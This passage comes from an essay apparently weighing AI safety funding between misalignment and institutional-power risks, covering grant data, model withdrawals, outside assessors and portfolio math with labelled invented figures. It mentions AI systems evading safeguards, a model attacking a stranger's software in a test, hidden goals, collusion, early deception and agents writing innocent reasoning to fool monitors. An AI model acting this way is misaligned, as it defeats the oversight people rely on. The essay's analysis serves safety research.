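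This looks like a striking shift away from the agentic model's usual priorities, but critics in the comments gave good reasons for caution. One wrote that the organisers had invited people with similar views, given them widely read memos that argued for more work on human takeovers, and then polled them. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. The same critic thought the question was confusing. Some attendees may have wanted more spending on every danger, while others treated the budget as fixed and moved money from one danger to another.

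Even if the result is right, it supports work on power concentration more than work on gradual disempowerment, which precautions against coups would do little to prevent.

Memos from the summit also showed broad agreement that the field lacks talented people more than money. If so, the next $10 million will mostly raise salaries unless it also brings in new people. One respondent thought most existing AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the laboratories. A foundation that funds such a fellowship to strengthen outside scrutiny of the laboratories might end up training their staff.

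National security staff were largely missing from these surveys. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 people in the field, including current and former US officials, military officers and outside specialists. The survey closed before the recent incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems, so the answers may already be out of date. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* quotes one comment that those incidents would surely have influenced the results.

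*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists research topics that its contributors agreed on, though they did not all agree on how to rank them. It also warns that developing better tools for managing risk does little by itself to share AI's benefits fairly or to check power.

Funders still need an institutional version of O'Brien and colleagues' question, such as whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress on showing that a ministry can work for a week without its AI agents. The people who run employment offices, tax authorities and courts should be among the respondents, because they would have to do much of the work. None of these surveys specifically targeted them.

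### Two decades of grants

Spending records are less subjective than surveys, but they have gaps too. A dataset from July 2026 lists 323 events in AI safety since 2005, including 79 itemised grants totalling about $764 million. Philanthropists provided nearly all the money until about 2020, and governments have since become major funders.

| Funder | Itemised grants |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | $177 million |
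| UK AI Security Institute | $159 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $144 million |
| ARIA, a British government research agency | $74 million |
| All others | $210 million |

The British institute's total combines £100 million ($125 million) from the government with about $34 million for the Alignment Project, a fund the institute leads to support alignment research elsewhere. The fund's backers include OpenAI and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The British government also runs job centres, courts and tax offices, but the money it labels as AI safety has gone mainly to technical work. This may reflect which department funded the work, since a job centre's budget would never appear in such a dataset.

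About 43% of the $764 million ($326 million) went to field-building, which covers training, fellowships and organisations that pass money on to others. Evaluations received about $97 million, almost all of it in 2024 and 2025. Governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, about three-quarters of the $24.6 million that technical safety received that year. On these figures, governance was largely not neglected relative to technical work by 2023.

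But the categories don't include economic policy. The compiler sorted events into foundations and strategy, technical safety, governance and infrastructure, and AI capabilities. A trial of insurance against falling wages would fit none of these, and neither would research on keeping officials able to work without AI. The compiler wasn't looking for most institutional work, so the dataset can't show how little money that work receives.

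The compiler lists several other problems. Some entries are government budgets that officials have announced but may not have spent. Recent years look busier partly because the compiler searched them more thoroughly. Totals for the same funder can also differ widely. Coefficient Giving's itemised grants add up to $177 million, but its annual totals, which include grants not itemised in the dataset, come to about $305 million. For technical safety in 2024 alone, the estimate from its grants database is about $28 million, while the organisation puts the figure at about $50 million.

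Funding promises are even less reliable. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, announced about $160 million when it launched in 2022. It had paid out only $18.7 million to named AI safety projects by the time the exchange collapsed that November.

### The OpenAI Foundation's new programmes

The largest new commitment to institutional work comes from an unlikely source. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed an initial $250 million to AI's effects on the economy. That is about a third of all the itemised grants in the dataset. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, divide the programme into three parts:

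1. Measuring and forecasting how AI changes work, and whether the gains go to workers, firms, consumers, governments or owners of capital.
2. Supporting workers and communities through the disruption, for example with easier access to unemployment insurance and help moving into growing sectors.
3. Designing longer-term ways to share the gains, such as public wealth funds, taxes on exceptional profits, and rights to capital or computing power.

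Siddarth and Zaremba argue that people don't need to know how the economy will change before they prepare for it. They want to develop options that governments can test now and expand if wages start to matter less. Their argument resembles the case against waiting for aligned AI, since a government that waits to design a wealth fund until its citizens have lost their bargaining power may never set one up.

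Most of the programme concerns income, which is only part of the institutional model. A person could receive a generous share of a national wealth fund and still have no influence over the government that runs it. The foundation also wants to give workers a say in how employers use AI and citizens a voice in the institutions that shape economic change. The programme could address the loss of control directly if those projects receive a large share of the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution makes people more comfortable but more dependent on the state, and the programme may have the same effect if those projects receive little.

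The foundation also has an interest in the results, because some of the proposals it plans to study, such as taxes on exceptional profits, would cost companies like OpenAI money. This gives other funders a reason to support work on the same proposals, though researchers need not refuse the foundation's grants because of it.

A week after announcing the economic programme, the foundation described a second one, for "AI resilience". Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme aims to prevent engineered pandemics, protect critical computer systems, make AI models safe, and study AI's effects on young people.

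According to Zaremba, OpenAI's early team believed that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving technical alignment. The foundation still calls alignment critical, but now considers it "only one part of the puzzle". Zaremba's reason is that AI is spreading across industries and countries, so society will also need independent research, public infrastructure, cooperation within the industry and new fields of expertise. Zaremba compares this to electricity, which became safe through circuit breakers, building codes and independent testing bodies as well as better appliances.

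The analogy with electricity works well for accidents and misuse, but less well for the main risks in the agentic and institutional models. AI systems might try to get around their safeguards, which electricity can't do. AI could also replace the people who run institutions, whereas cities that installed electricity still needed people to run them. Three of the four resilience areas mainly address misuse or harm to users. The fourth, model safety, falls under the agentic model, and none of the four is mainly about keeping people able to run institutions.

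Zaremba doesn't say how the foundation will divide the $130 million. If the four areas received equal shares, model safety would get about $33 million, roughly an eighth of the commitment to economic futures. That wouldn't necessarily mean the foundation considers misalignment a smaller danger. Zaremba notes that AI companies already invest substantial resources in model safety, and wants outside money to support independent evaluators and public ways of checking that AI is safe in use. If companies would pay for much alignment work anyway, it makes sense for the foundation to spend more of its money elsewhere.

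The economic programme could also change what other funders should do. In the invented budget example, institutional work received $10 million a year, and the next $10 million lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. If the foundation spent its $250 million evenly over five years, and all of it counted as institutional work, the yearly budget would rise to $60 million. The next $10 million would then lower the probability by 0.044 points, still more than the 0.028 points from agentic work. A second programme of the same size would reduce the institutional figure to 0.025 points, slightly less than the agentic one.

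### Money that has not arrived yet

Coefficient Giving has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, but its current spending in the area is hard to determine. It directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025 but didn't publish a total for AI. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that total from the organisation's public grants, but has no figure for unpublished grants.

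Individual grants give some idea of Coefficient Giving's priorities. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it supports Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, with a $36 million grant. It also plans to spend $10–30 million on research, policy and other work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). This second programme could support work relevant to the institutional model, though many people would classify it as global health.

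Both sums are small compared with Coefficient Giving's other funding. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion. The $825 million increase exceeds the total of all the itemised AI safety grants in the July dataset. Coefficient Giving said it was speeding up its spending because it expected donors to give much more in the coming years.

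Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, Stan reports. This projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. If 1% of the $40 billion went to AI safety or institutional work, that would be $400 million a year, more than half the total the dataset records over two decades.

The prospect of so much money changes what is worth funding now. A grant loses some of its value if it only pays for work that richer donors would have funded a year later. Training people or testing which projects succeed, however, could make the later money more effective. But funders shouldn't count on the $40 billion. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' market value. If their shares fell sharply after a serious accident, there could be less money to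 investigate it.

### Which budgets to count

A funder who counts only grants can think a research area is more neglected than it is. The July dataset contains only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. But Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, raised $50 million from investors, which the compiler counts separately, and Anthropic pays for its own interpretability team.

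Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and Zaremba gives no figure for it. Even specific promises can be hard to express in dollars. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI, but the dataset gives no dollar value for the promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

Funding for institutional work on AI risk is hard to measure because the relevant public budgets, though often huge and visible, mostly serve other purposes. Labour ministries collect employment statistics and help people find work, and welfare systems support people who have no wages. The field is one of the best funded in the world if all of this counts as institutional work on AI, but if none of it does, even a few million dollars would make a noticeable difference.

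Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI companies spend $2 billion a year on safety and that labour ministries and welfare systems spend $50 billion. The next table applies the earlier formula to three ways of counting this spending. In the last row, the funder decides that 10% of the companies' spending and 0.2% of the public spending go to the same kind of work the next grant would fund.

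| What the funder counts | Agentic budget | Effect of next $10 million | Institutional budget | Effect of next $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist grants only | $200 million | 0.028 points | $10 million | 0.2 points |
| All company and public spending too | $2.2 billion | 0.0026 points | $50 billion | 0.00006 points |
| Only spending on similar work | $400 million | 0.014 points | $110 million | 0.025 points |

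Money for institutional work does seven times as much good as money for agentic work if only specialist grants are counted, but agentic money does about 45 times as much good if all spending is counted. If only similar work is counted, institutional money does nearly twice as much good. That estimate assumes that 0.2% of public spending is relevant, and the advantage disappears if the share is 0.4%. Nobody has measured this share, so there is reason for some caution about claims that institutional work is neglected.

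The last method is still the most sensible of the three. Unemployment benefits help the pump maker's buyers if they lose their jobs, but they don't help the firm keep anyone who can judge a steel contract. Likewise, the money a company spends on making its AI agents follow instructions doesn't pay for an outside assessor who might delay their release. A funder should therefore ask what each budget pays for before deciding that an area has enough money.

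The formula also leaves out the chance that a small grant will change how a government spends its own, much larger budget. If a $1 million trial led a ministry to move 0.1% of a $50 billion annual budget to a better programme, it would redirect $50 million a year. Siddarth and Zaremba plan to help governments deliver such programmes, and the value of that work will depend on whether officials act on the trial results.

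## Policies that help under one model and harm under the other

The budget formula assumes that spending to reduce one danger doesn't affect the other. That assumption is false for some of the most ambitious policies, so if a funder backs both kinds of work, one project may undo the other.

### One national laboratory

Douglas gives the example of a government that moves all advanced AI development into one national laboratory. He guesses that this would make misuse less likely and would reduce racing between developers, which would lower the risk of misalignment. But it might make a coup more likely. It would also leave the rest of society less prepared for advanced AI, and citizens weaker against the state even if nobody attempted a coup.

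The number of laboratories affects the two dangers differently. One careless laboratory is enough to release a dangerous system, whereas someone who wants to seize power with AI will struggle if rival laboratories have equally good AI and resist. Suppose, using invented figures, that each laboratory has a 3% chance of releasing a catastrophic system and a 10% chance of falling under a plotter's control, and that if there are five laboratories, a plotter must control three to succeed.

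| | Five laboratories | One laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic release | 14% | 3% |
| Seizure of power | 1% | 10% |

The single laboratory is slightly safer, with a total risk of about 13% against 15% for the five. If the chance of a plotter gaining control of any one laboratory were 15% instead of 10%, the five would be safer. Nobody can estimate these chances well enough to know which arrangement is safer, so I would distrust anyone who is confident either way.

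The calculation also assumes that the five laboratories would fall independently, which is doubtful if one president can pressure all of them at once.

Merging the developers would do little to help the pump maker. Its rivals would still be dropping their approval steps, and every firm would be buying its agents from the same supplier. Before a government builds a national laboratory, anyone who favours one because of misalignment should at least fund work on who could dismiss its director, read its logs and use its systems.

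### AI that does whatever its owner wants

Perfectly obedient AI would remove the agentic danger, but it would also remove a protection against people who try to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how a small group could use AI to do this, and Davidson discusses the report in AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The argument is much like the one about AI takeover, except that the superhuman AI seizes power for the small group that controls it instead of for itself. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse, but they would not need these people if obedient AI could do the same work.

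Davidson considers this danger about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he proposes AI that follows the law and its organisation's rules, and that reports suspicious activity to several powerful people, instead of simply obeying a chief executive or a president. If such systems were in place before events sped up, they would help preserve the balance of power.

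This looks risky under the agentic model, because a system that may act against its owner must judge when to do so. Mythos 5 argued that a real software maintainer was simulated, and a system could reason just as badly about whether its owner was plotting. False alarms would also be common. If one instruction in a million belongs to a real plot, and the AI wrongly suspects one innocent instruction in 10,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every true one.

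Refusal is a better compromise than reporting or resistance. If the pump maker's agents decline to help the chief executive secretly profit from the company's contracts, people still control what happens next. A mistaken refusal causes some delay. An agent allowed to refuse but not to report or resist also has less room to pursue its own goal, though a refusal at the wrong moment could still do harm.

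Institutions can supply some of the resistance that obedient AI would lack. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests extending the US Senate's power to confirm the government's principal officers by requiring its consent for major AI deployments too. The Senate doesn't confirm every junior official because that would be impractical and one bad official can do only limited damage, but an AI system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. Requiring consent would restrain the president without relying on the AI to judge anyone.

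Research on detecting hidden goals in AI systems helps against both dangers. A system that is secretly loyal to a person looks to an examiner much like one with a hidden goal of its own, so methods that expose one should often expose the other. That benefit disappears if the person the system is loyal to also chooses the examiners.

### The power to withdraw a model

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, raised a version of this conflict in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as setting up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government 30 days to examine a powerful new system before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A classified test of hacking ability determines which systems qualify. The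 order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic privately agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos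 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

OpenAI had limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and got permission for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning critic of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that a programme isn't really voluntary if the government punishes companies that don't cooperate. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

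Under the agentic model, this power is welcome because work on Carlsmith's fifth premise includes the ability to withdraw a system, and here a government withdrew one in an evening. But the review concentrates on what a system could do to computer networks and leaves aside what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to attack anyone. In July, the month the controls ended, Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project in the British government's test. The June dispute was about a different problem, users getting past a model's safeguards. The review also doesn't cover a developer's internal use of its own systems.

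Under the institutional model, the secrecy makes this arrangement dangerous because it concentrates power. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In November, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement reached after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) points out that large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out.

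The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other, or who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. These abuses are hypothetical, and the centre accepts that the June order may have been legitimate. But outsiders would struggle to detect such an abuse, and courts may not help much either. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a basis in statute, but a company that gives way to an informal request has no order to challenge.

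The government's testers are in a weak position to object. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the federal centre that tests AI has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and was recently asked to report informally to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Closer ties to the president may bring the centre more money and influence, as some people think, but they would also make it harder to publish an independent finding.

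Most of this conflict comes from how the government used the power, so better rules could reduce it. The Atlantic Council wants public criteria for restricting an AI model and a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government suspends one. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The time limit and the reports to Congress seem right under both models of risk, but requiring ongoing harm does not, because a deceptive system may cause no visible harm until it is too late to withdraw it. A better trigger would be a finding that a system has dangerous abilities and that its safeguards have failed.

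During the 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, firms that relied on it had to switch to another model, stop work or do the work themselves. A cheap survey asking which they did would show how far people could still take decisions back from AI, at least when only one supplier disappeared.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

People who distrust both companies and presidents often recommend independent assessors. In September, after the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

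| Assessor | Subject | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what staff say, or Apollo must establish it independently, before publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
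| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This work is useful under the agentic model, and no law forced OpenAI to allow it. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But assessors have much less access than employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak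 to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves team members in many cases and can choose whom the team interviews. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired make much the same complaint. They had worked closely on the outside investigation of the breach and see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

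The agreements help much less under the institutional model. All four assessments concern AI systems or the tests and safeguards around them. As Mowshowitz notes, none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor could therefore establish that a monitor works without learning whether managers ignored its alert, which is roughly what happened on 27 June. To find that out, assessors would need to read internal messages, interview whomever they chose and trace a decision from the first warning to the person who overruled it.

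The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, goes a little further on paper. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

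A proposal by Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, has more force. The government would accredit private organisations to work inside the laboratories, and they could call in federal and state enforcers when a company fell short. Having several accredited bodies and several enforcers would make the system harder for one company or one president to capture. But accredited staff inside OpenAI would not find out who approves steel contracts at the pump maker. Trahan also wants employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, which would help a little with the institutional danger but would miss firms that keep their buyers employed and stop listening to them.

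### Reports and a slower pace

Incident reports have a similar gap. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI says voluntary reports are insufficient and wants mandatory ones, backed by powers to investigate and access to information about how companies use AI internally. That would clearly help against misaligned systems. Whether it also helps against power concentration depends on who reads the reports. Under Anthropic's July agreement, information about malicious activity goes to the government, which already knows more than the public does. Publishing reports, with a delay if a security flaw is still unfixed, would let legislators, journalists and rival companies use them too. A government should also have to report each time it asks a developer to hold back a model.

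Slowing AI development gives alignment researchers and legislators more time, but it may not be the safest choice under both models. Suppose the pump maker's agents can already handle 60% of its purchasing decisions, and managers hand over another 10% of the total each year. If developers stopped improving AI for three years, the firm would still hand over 30% in that time, just as it would have without the pause. A pause slows delegation only once firms have handed over all the decisions that existing systems can handle. Until then, the institutional danger calls for limits on use, such as the signature law, and those do little about a misaligned system inside a laboratory.

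The slowdown's effect on power also depends on who enforces it. An agreement that several governments can inspect spreads power more widely than one office with secret criteria does. The slowdown also has a downside if both models are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies, whose typical harms include inequality.

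### What resilience would have to mean

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They want a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call societal resilience the most neglected. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They accept that slowing down can help society gain time, but object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

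They are announcing a research organisation built around these ideas, so they have some interest in finding the area neglected. The larger problem is that "resilience" covers measures with opposite effects on the institutional danger. For example, a hospital that fears cyberattacks could use AI agents to find and repair weaknesses in its software every night. Attacks by criminals or misaligned AI systems would be less likely to succeed, but after a few years the hospital might have nobody who understood its network. It could instead train staff to run the wards for a week with the network switched off, which would limit the damage from an attack and also keep people able to take decisions back from AI.

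The second kind of resilience helps under both models because it makes both kinds of dependence easier to reverse, though it won't stop a superhuman system that has already gained power elsewhere or give citizens a say in how the hospital is run. Competition also eliminates this kind first, since a week of slow work every year costs money and most years nothing goes wrong. If only one hospital pays for the drill, it will look inefficient beside its neighbours, so regulators would have to require the drill of every hospital and publish which ones failed.

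## Whether a mixed portfolio hedges or dilutes effort

A week without AI would help under both models, but few other measures would, so most of a budget has to go to one kind of work or the other. Splitting the money between them is prudent under fairly ordinary assumptions but wasteful under others that are nearly as easy to defend.

### When the first money does the most good

In an example with invented figures, a field has 98 units of money to divide between agentic and institutional work. Spending *x* units on agentic work does 3 × ln(1 + *x*) points of good, and spending *y* on institutional work does ln(1 + *y*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The same amount of money therefore does three times as much good when spent on agentic work. Both areas have diminishing returns, so each further unit does less good than the one before.

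The best split is the one at which the next unit would do equal good in either area:

3 / (1 + *x*) = 1 / (1 + *y*)

With 98 units in total, that means 74 for agentic work and 24 for institutional work.

| Agentic / institutional | Good done | Shortfall from the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 74 / 24 | 16.17 | none |
| 49 / 49 | 15.65 | 3% |
| 98 / 0 | 13.79 | 15% |
| 0 / 98 | 4.60 | 72% |

Putting all the money into the more productive area loses almost five times as much as splitting it evenly. The 98th unit of agentic work adds only 0.03 points, while the first unit of institutional work would have added 0.69.

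An even split also protects a funder who is wrong about which area is more productive. If institutional work actually achieved three times as much, the 74/24 split would fall 14% short of the best split, but the even split would still lose only 3%. A funder with no idea which area is more productive should therefore divide the money equally, while one who is fairly sure should give more to that area and still fund the other.

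There is some reason to expect real fields to behave like this. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that returns are roughly logarithmic wherever people face many separate problems of very different difficulty and solve the easiest ones first. The argument covers both research and areas such as lobbying for related policy changes. One example is drug research, where spending has grown exponentially but the number of drugs that American regulators approve has risen only roughly linearly.

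Cotton-Barratt expects the pattern to break down at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher than the curve predicts, and near its end, when they may be lower. Institutional work on AI risk is close to its beginning, so if its early opportunities are unusually good, the 74/24 split gives it too little.

### When small efforts achieve nothing

The advice reverses if there is a threshold effect, where work in either area does no good until spending there reaches 60 units and follows the same formula from then on. The even split puts 49 units into each area and achieves nothing. The 74/24 split drops to 12.95 points because its 24 institutional units are wasted. The best choice is to put all 98 units into agentic work, which scores 13.79 points.

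This conclusion depends on the budget and on both areas having a threshold. With 120 units, a field could spend 60 on each area and get 16.44 points, against 14.39 from agentic work alone. If only institutional work had a threshold, the best way to spend 98 units would be to put 60 there and 38 into agentic work, for 15.10 points, even though institutional work is less productive. A threshold is therefore always a reason to avoid funding an area below that level, but it justifies specialising only in some cases.

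Whether a threshold exists probably depends on the kind of work. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, an essay about donors' investments, compares research to drawing ideas from an urn. Any idea might be the one people need, but researchers try the most promising ideas first, so later draws are worth less. The essay contrasts this with an all-or-nothing view, on which safety research counts only if enough of it gets done in time. On that view, faster AI progress could make an extra researcher less valuable, not more, as most people believe, because the effort would be more likely to fail anyway.

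The urn describes research well, including research on institutions. A historian's study of lost expertise has some value even if nobody writes another. Efforts to change an institution can have thresholds. A bill that falls one vote short protects nobody, and a rule requiring drills without AI does little if only a few firms obey it. Technical work has thresholds too. The specialists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed doubted that $10 million would achieve much in computer security, and a method for aligning very capable AI may be worth little until it is nearly complete. A funder could reasonably assume that studies have smooth returns but that campaigns, security programmes and new public bodies have thresholds, and start those only with a plan for finishing them.

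### Two dangers to escape

People who favour a mixed portfolio often borrow the language of finance, which can mislead them. Investors spread money over many companies to avoid large swings, and accept a slightly lower average return in exchange. That trade doesn't help someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, because only the probability of the catastrophe matters. If one kind of work reduced that probability most per dollar at every level of spending, it would be best to fund only that work. The case for a mixture therefore has to rest on diminishing returns, on what people learn from trying several things, and on who is available to do the work.

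An investor can also live off one company if another fails, whereas people have to escape both the agentic danger and the institutional one. Take invented risks of 20% and 10%, and treat them as independent. The chance of surviving both is

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

The table shows how much it would help to halve either risk, and what changes if the agentic risk is really 80%.

| Agentic risk | Institutional risk | Survival | With institutional risk halved | With agentic risk halved |
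|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 72% | 76% | 81% |
| 80% | 10% | 18% | 19% | 54% |

Halving the institutional risk adds four percentage points in the first row but one in the second, where most of the futures in which the work would have helped have already ended in an AI takeover. Someone who thinks alignment is very likely to fail should therefore give institutional work less weight, even if they accept everything Kulveit and colleagues say about it. By the same reasoning, each success in alignment makes institutional work more valuable.

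The calculation also gives the same answers if the institutional danger comes later and 10% is its probability among those who survive the agentic one. It would fail if the two dangers were mutually exclusive, because halving the institutional risk would then add five points however large the agentic risk was. The interaction hardly matters when both risks are small. If the agentic risk is 2% and the institutional risk is 1%, halving the institutional risk adds 0.49 points instead of 0.5.

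Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued early on for variety within technical work. Nobody knew what design advanced AI would have. Experiments on existing systems would teach researchers a lot if advanced AI resembled them, but theory would matter more if it didn't. Krakovna wanted different teams to work from different assumptions, so that at least some of them would probably be right. On this view, a line of research is valuable if it covers a reasonable assumption that others neglect. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose theoretical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Krakovna also suggested that grantmakers might filter proposals for quality and then choose among the rest by lottery.

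The argument for hedging is sound for rival approaches to a single problem, where one success may be enough. If three independent approaches to alignment each have a 20% chance of working, there is a 49% chance that at least one does. The argument doesn't apply to the choice between the agentic and institutional models, which address different problems. If each problem independently had a 49% chance of being solved and both had to be solved, the chance of success would be only 24%. Institutional work can't make up for failed alignment, because a well-governed society can still lose power to an AI system that nobody can control.

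### Protections that fail together

In the invented example of three approaches to alignment, the 49% chance of success holds only if the approaches fail for unrelated reasons. The same condition applies to defence in depth, which means stacking several protections so that one can fail without disaster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together, which is worse than relying on the single technique.

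Even a small correlation between protections limits how much they can reduce the total risk. If there is a 2% chance of a condition that defeats all ten protections, such as an AI system that deceives people from early in its training, adding similar protections can't bring the total risk below 2%.

Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques by how they might fail. One way is that developers won't pay the extra cost. The other six are:

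- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A system learns to deceive early in training.
- AI systems collude.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes a system misbehave widely.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be no easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Likely to be too costly? | Other ways to fail |
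|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training favours answers that people rate highly | No | 5 of 6 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers against written principles | No | 6 of 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable system | No | 6 of 6 |
| Debate | Two systems argue before a human judge | Unclear | 5 of 6 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | No | 2 of 6 |
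| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker systems, whose joint work trains a stronger one | Yes | 1 of 6 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Yes | None certain, 2 unclear |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train AI, but they share almost all their weaknesses, so a developer who used all three would be much less safe than the number of techniques suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because debate should expose early deception that representation engineering might miss, and representation engineering is less vulnerable to most of debate's problems. Both could still fail if good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations, a weakness of every technique except Scientist AI. This is a strong reason to do the kind of research Kutasov and colleagues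 did at Anthropic on why some training carries over.

The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Some entries are debatable. For instance, they themselves list deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, which would raise its count from one to three. Nobody has shown that debate and representation engineering work together in a leading AI system. The exercise is most useful if foundations make a habit of asking, before they fund another safeguard, which existing ones would fail at the same time.

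Evidence from software suggests that separately built systems will often fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. AI models appear to do this too. In a test with twelve models and 224 problems, a majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Other research shows that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. A pump maker that buys its purchasing agents from one company and its monitoring AI from another may therefore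 get less protection than it would if the two systems' errors were independent.

Layered protections are less reliable against an intelligent opponent than against a hazard such as fire, because a capable AI system might test every barrier and plan a route through all of them. Five monitors that read an agent's written reasoning offer little more protection than one if the agent has learned to write innocent reasoning. Extra layers also make a system harder to understand, and each one can interfere with the rest. Against such an opponent, it may be better to build one protection that is very hard to defeat than many that are easy to defeat. Weak layers still help if they slow an attack or set off an alarm that someone acts on. At OpenAI on 27 June, the staff on call investigated an alarm and let the test continue.

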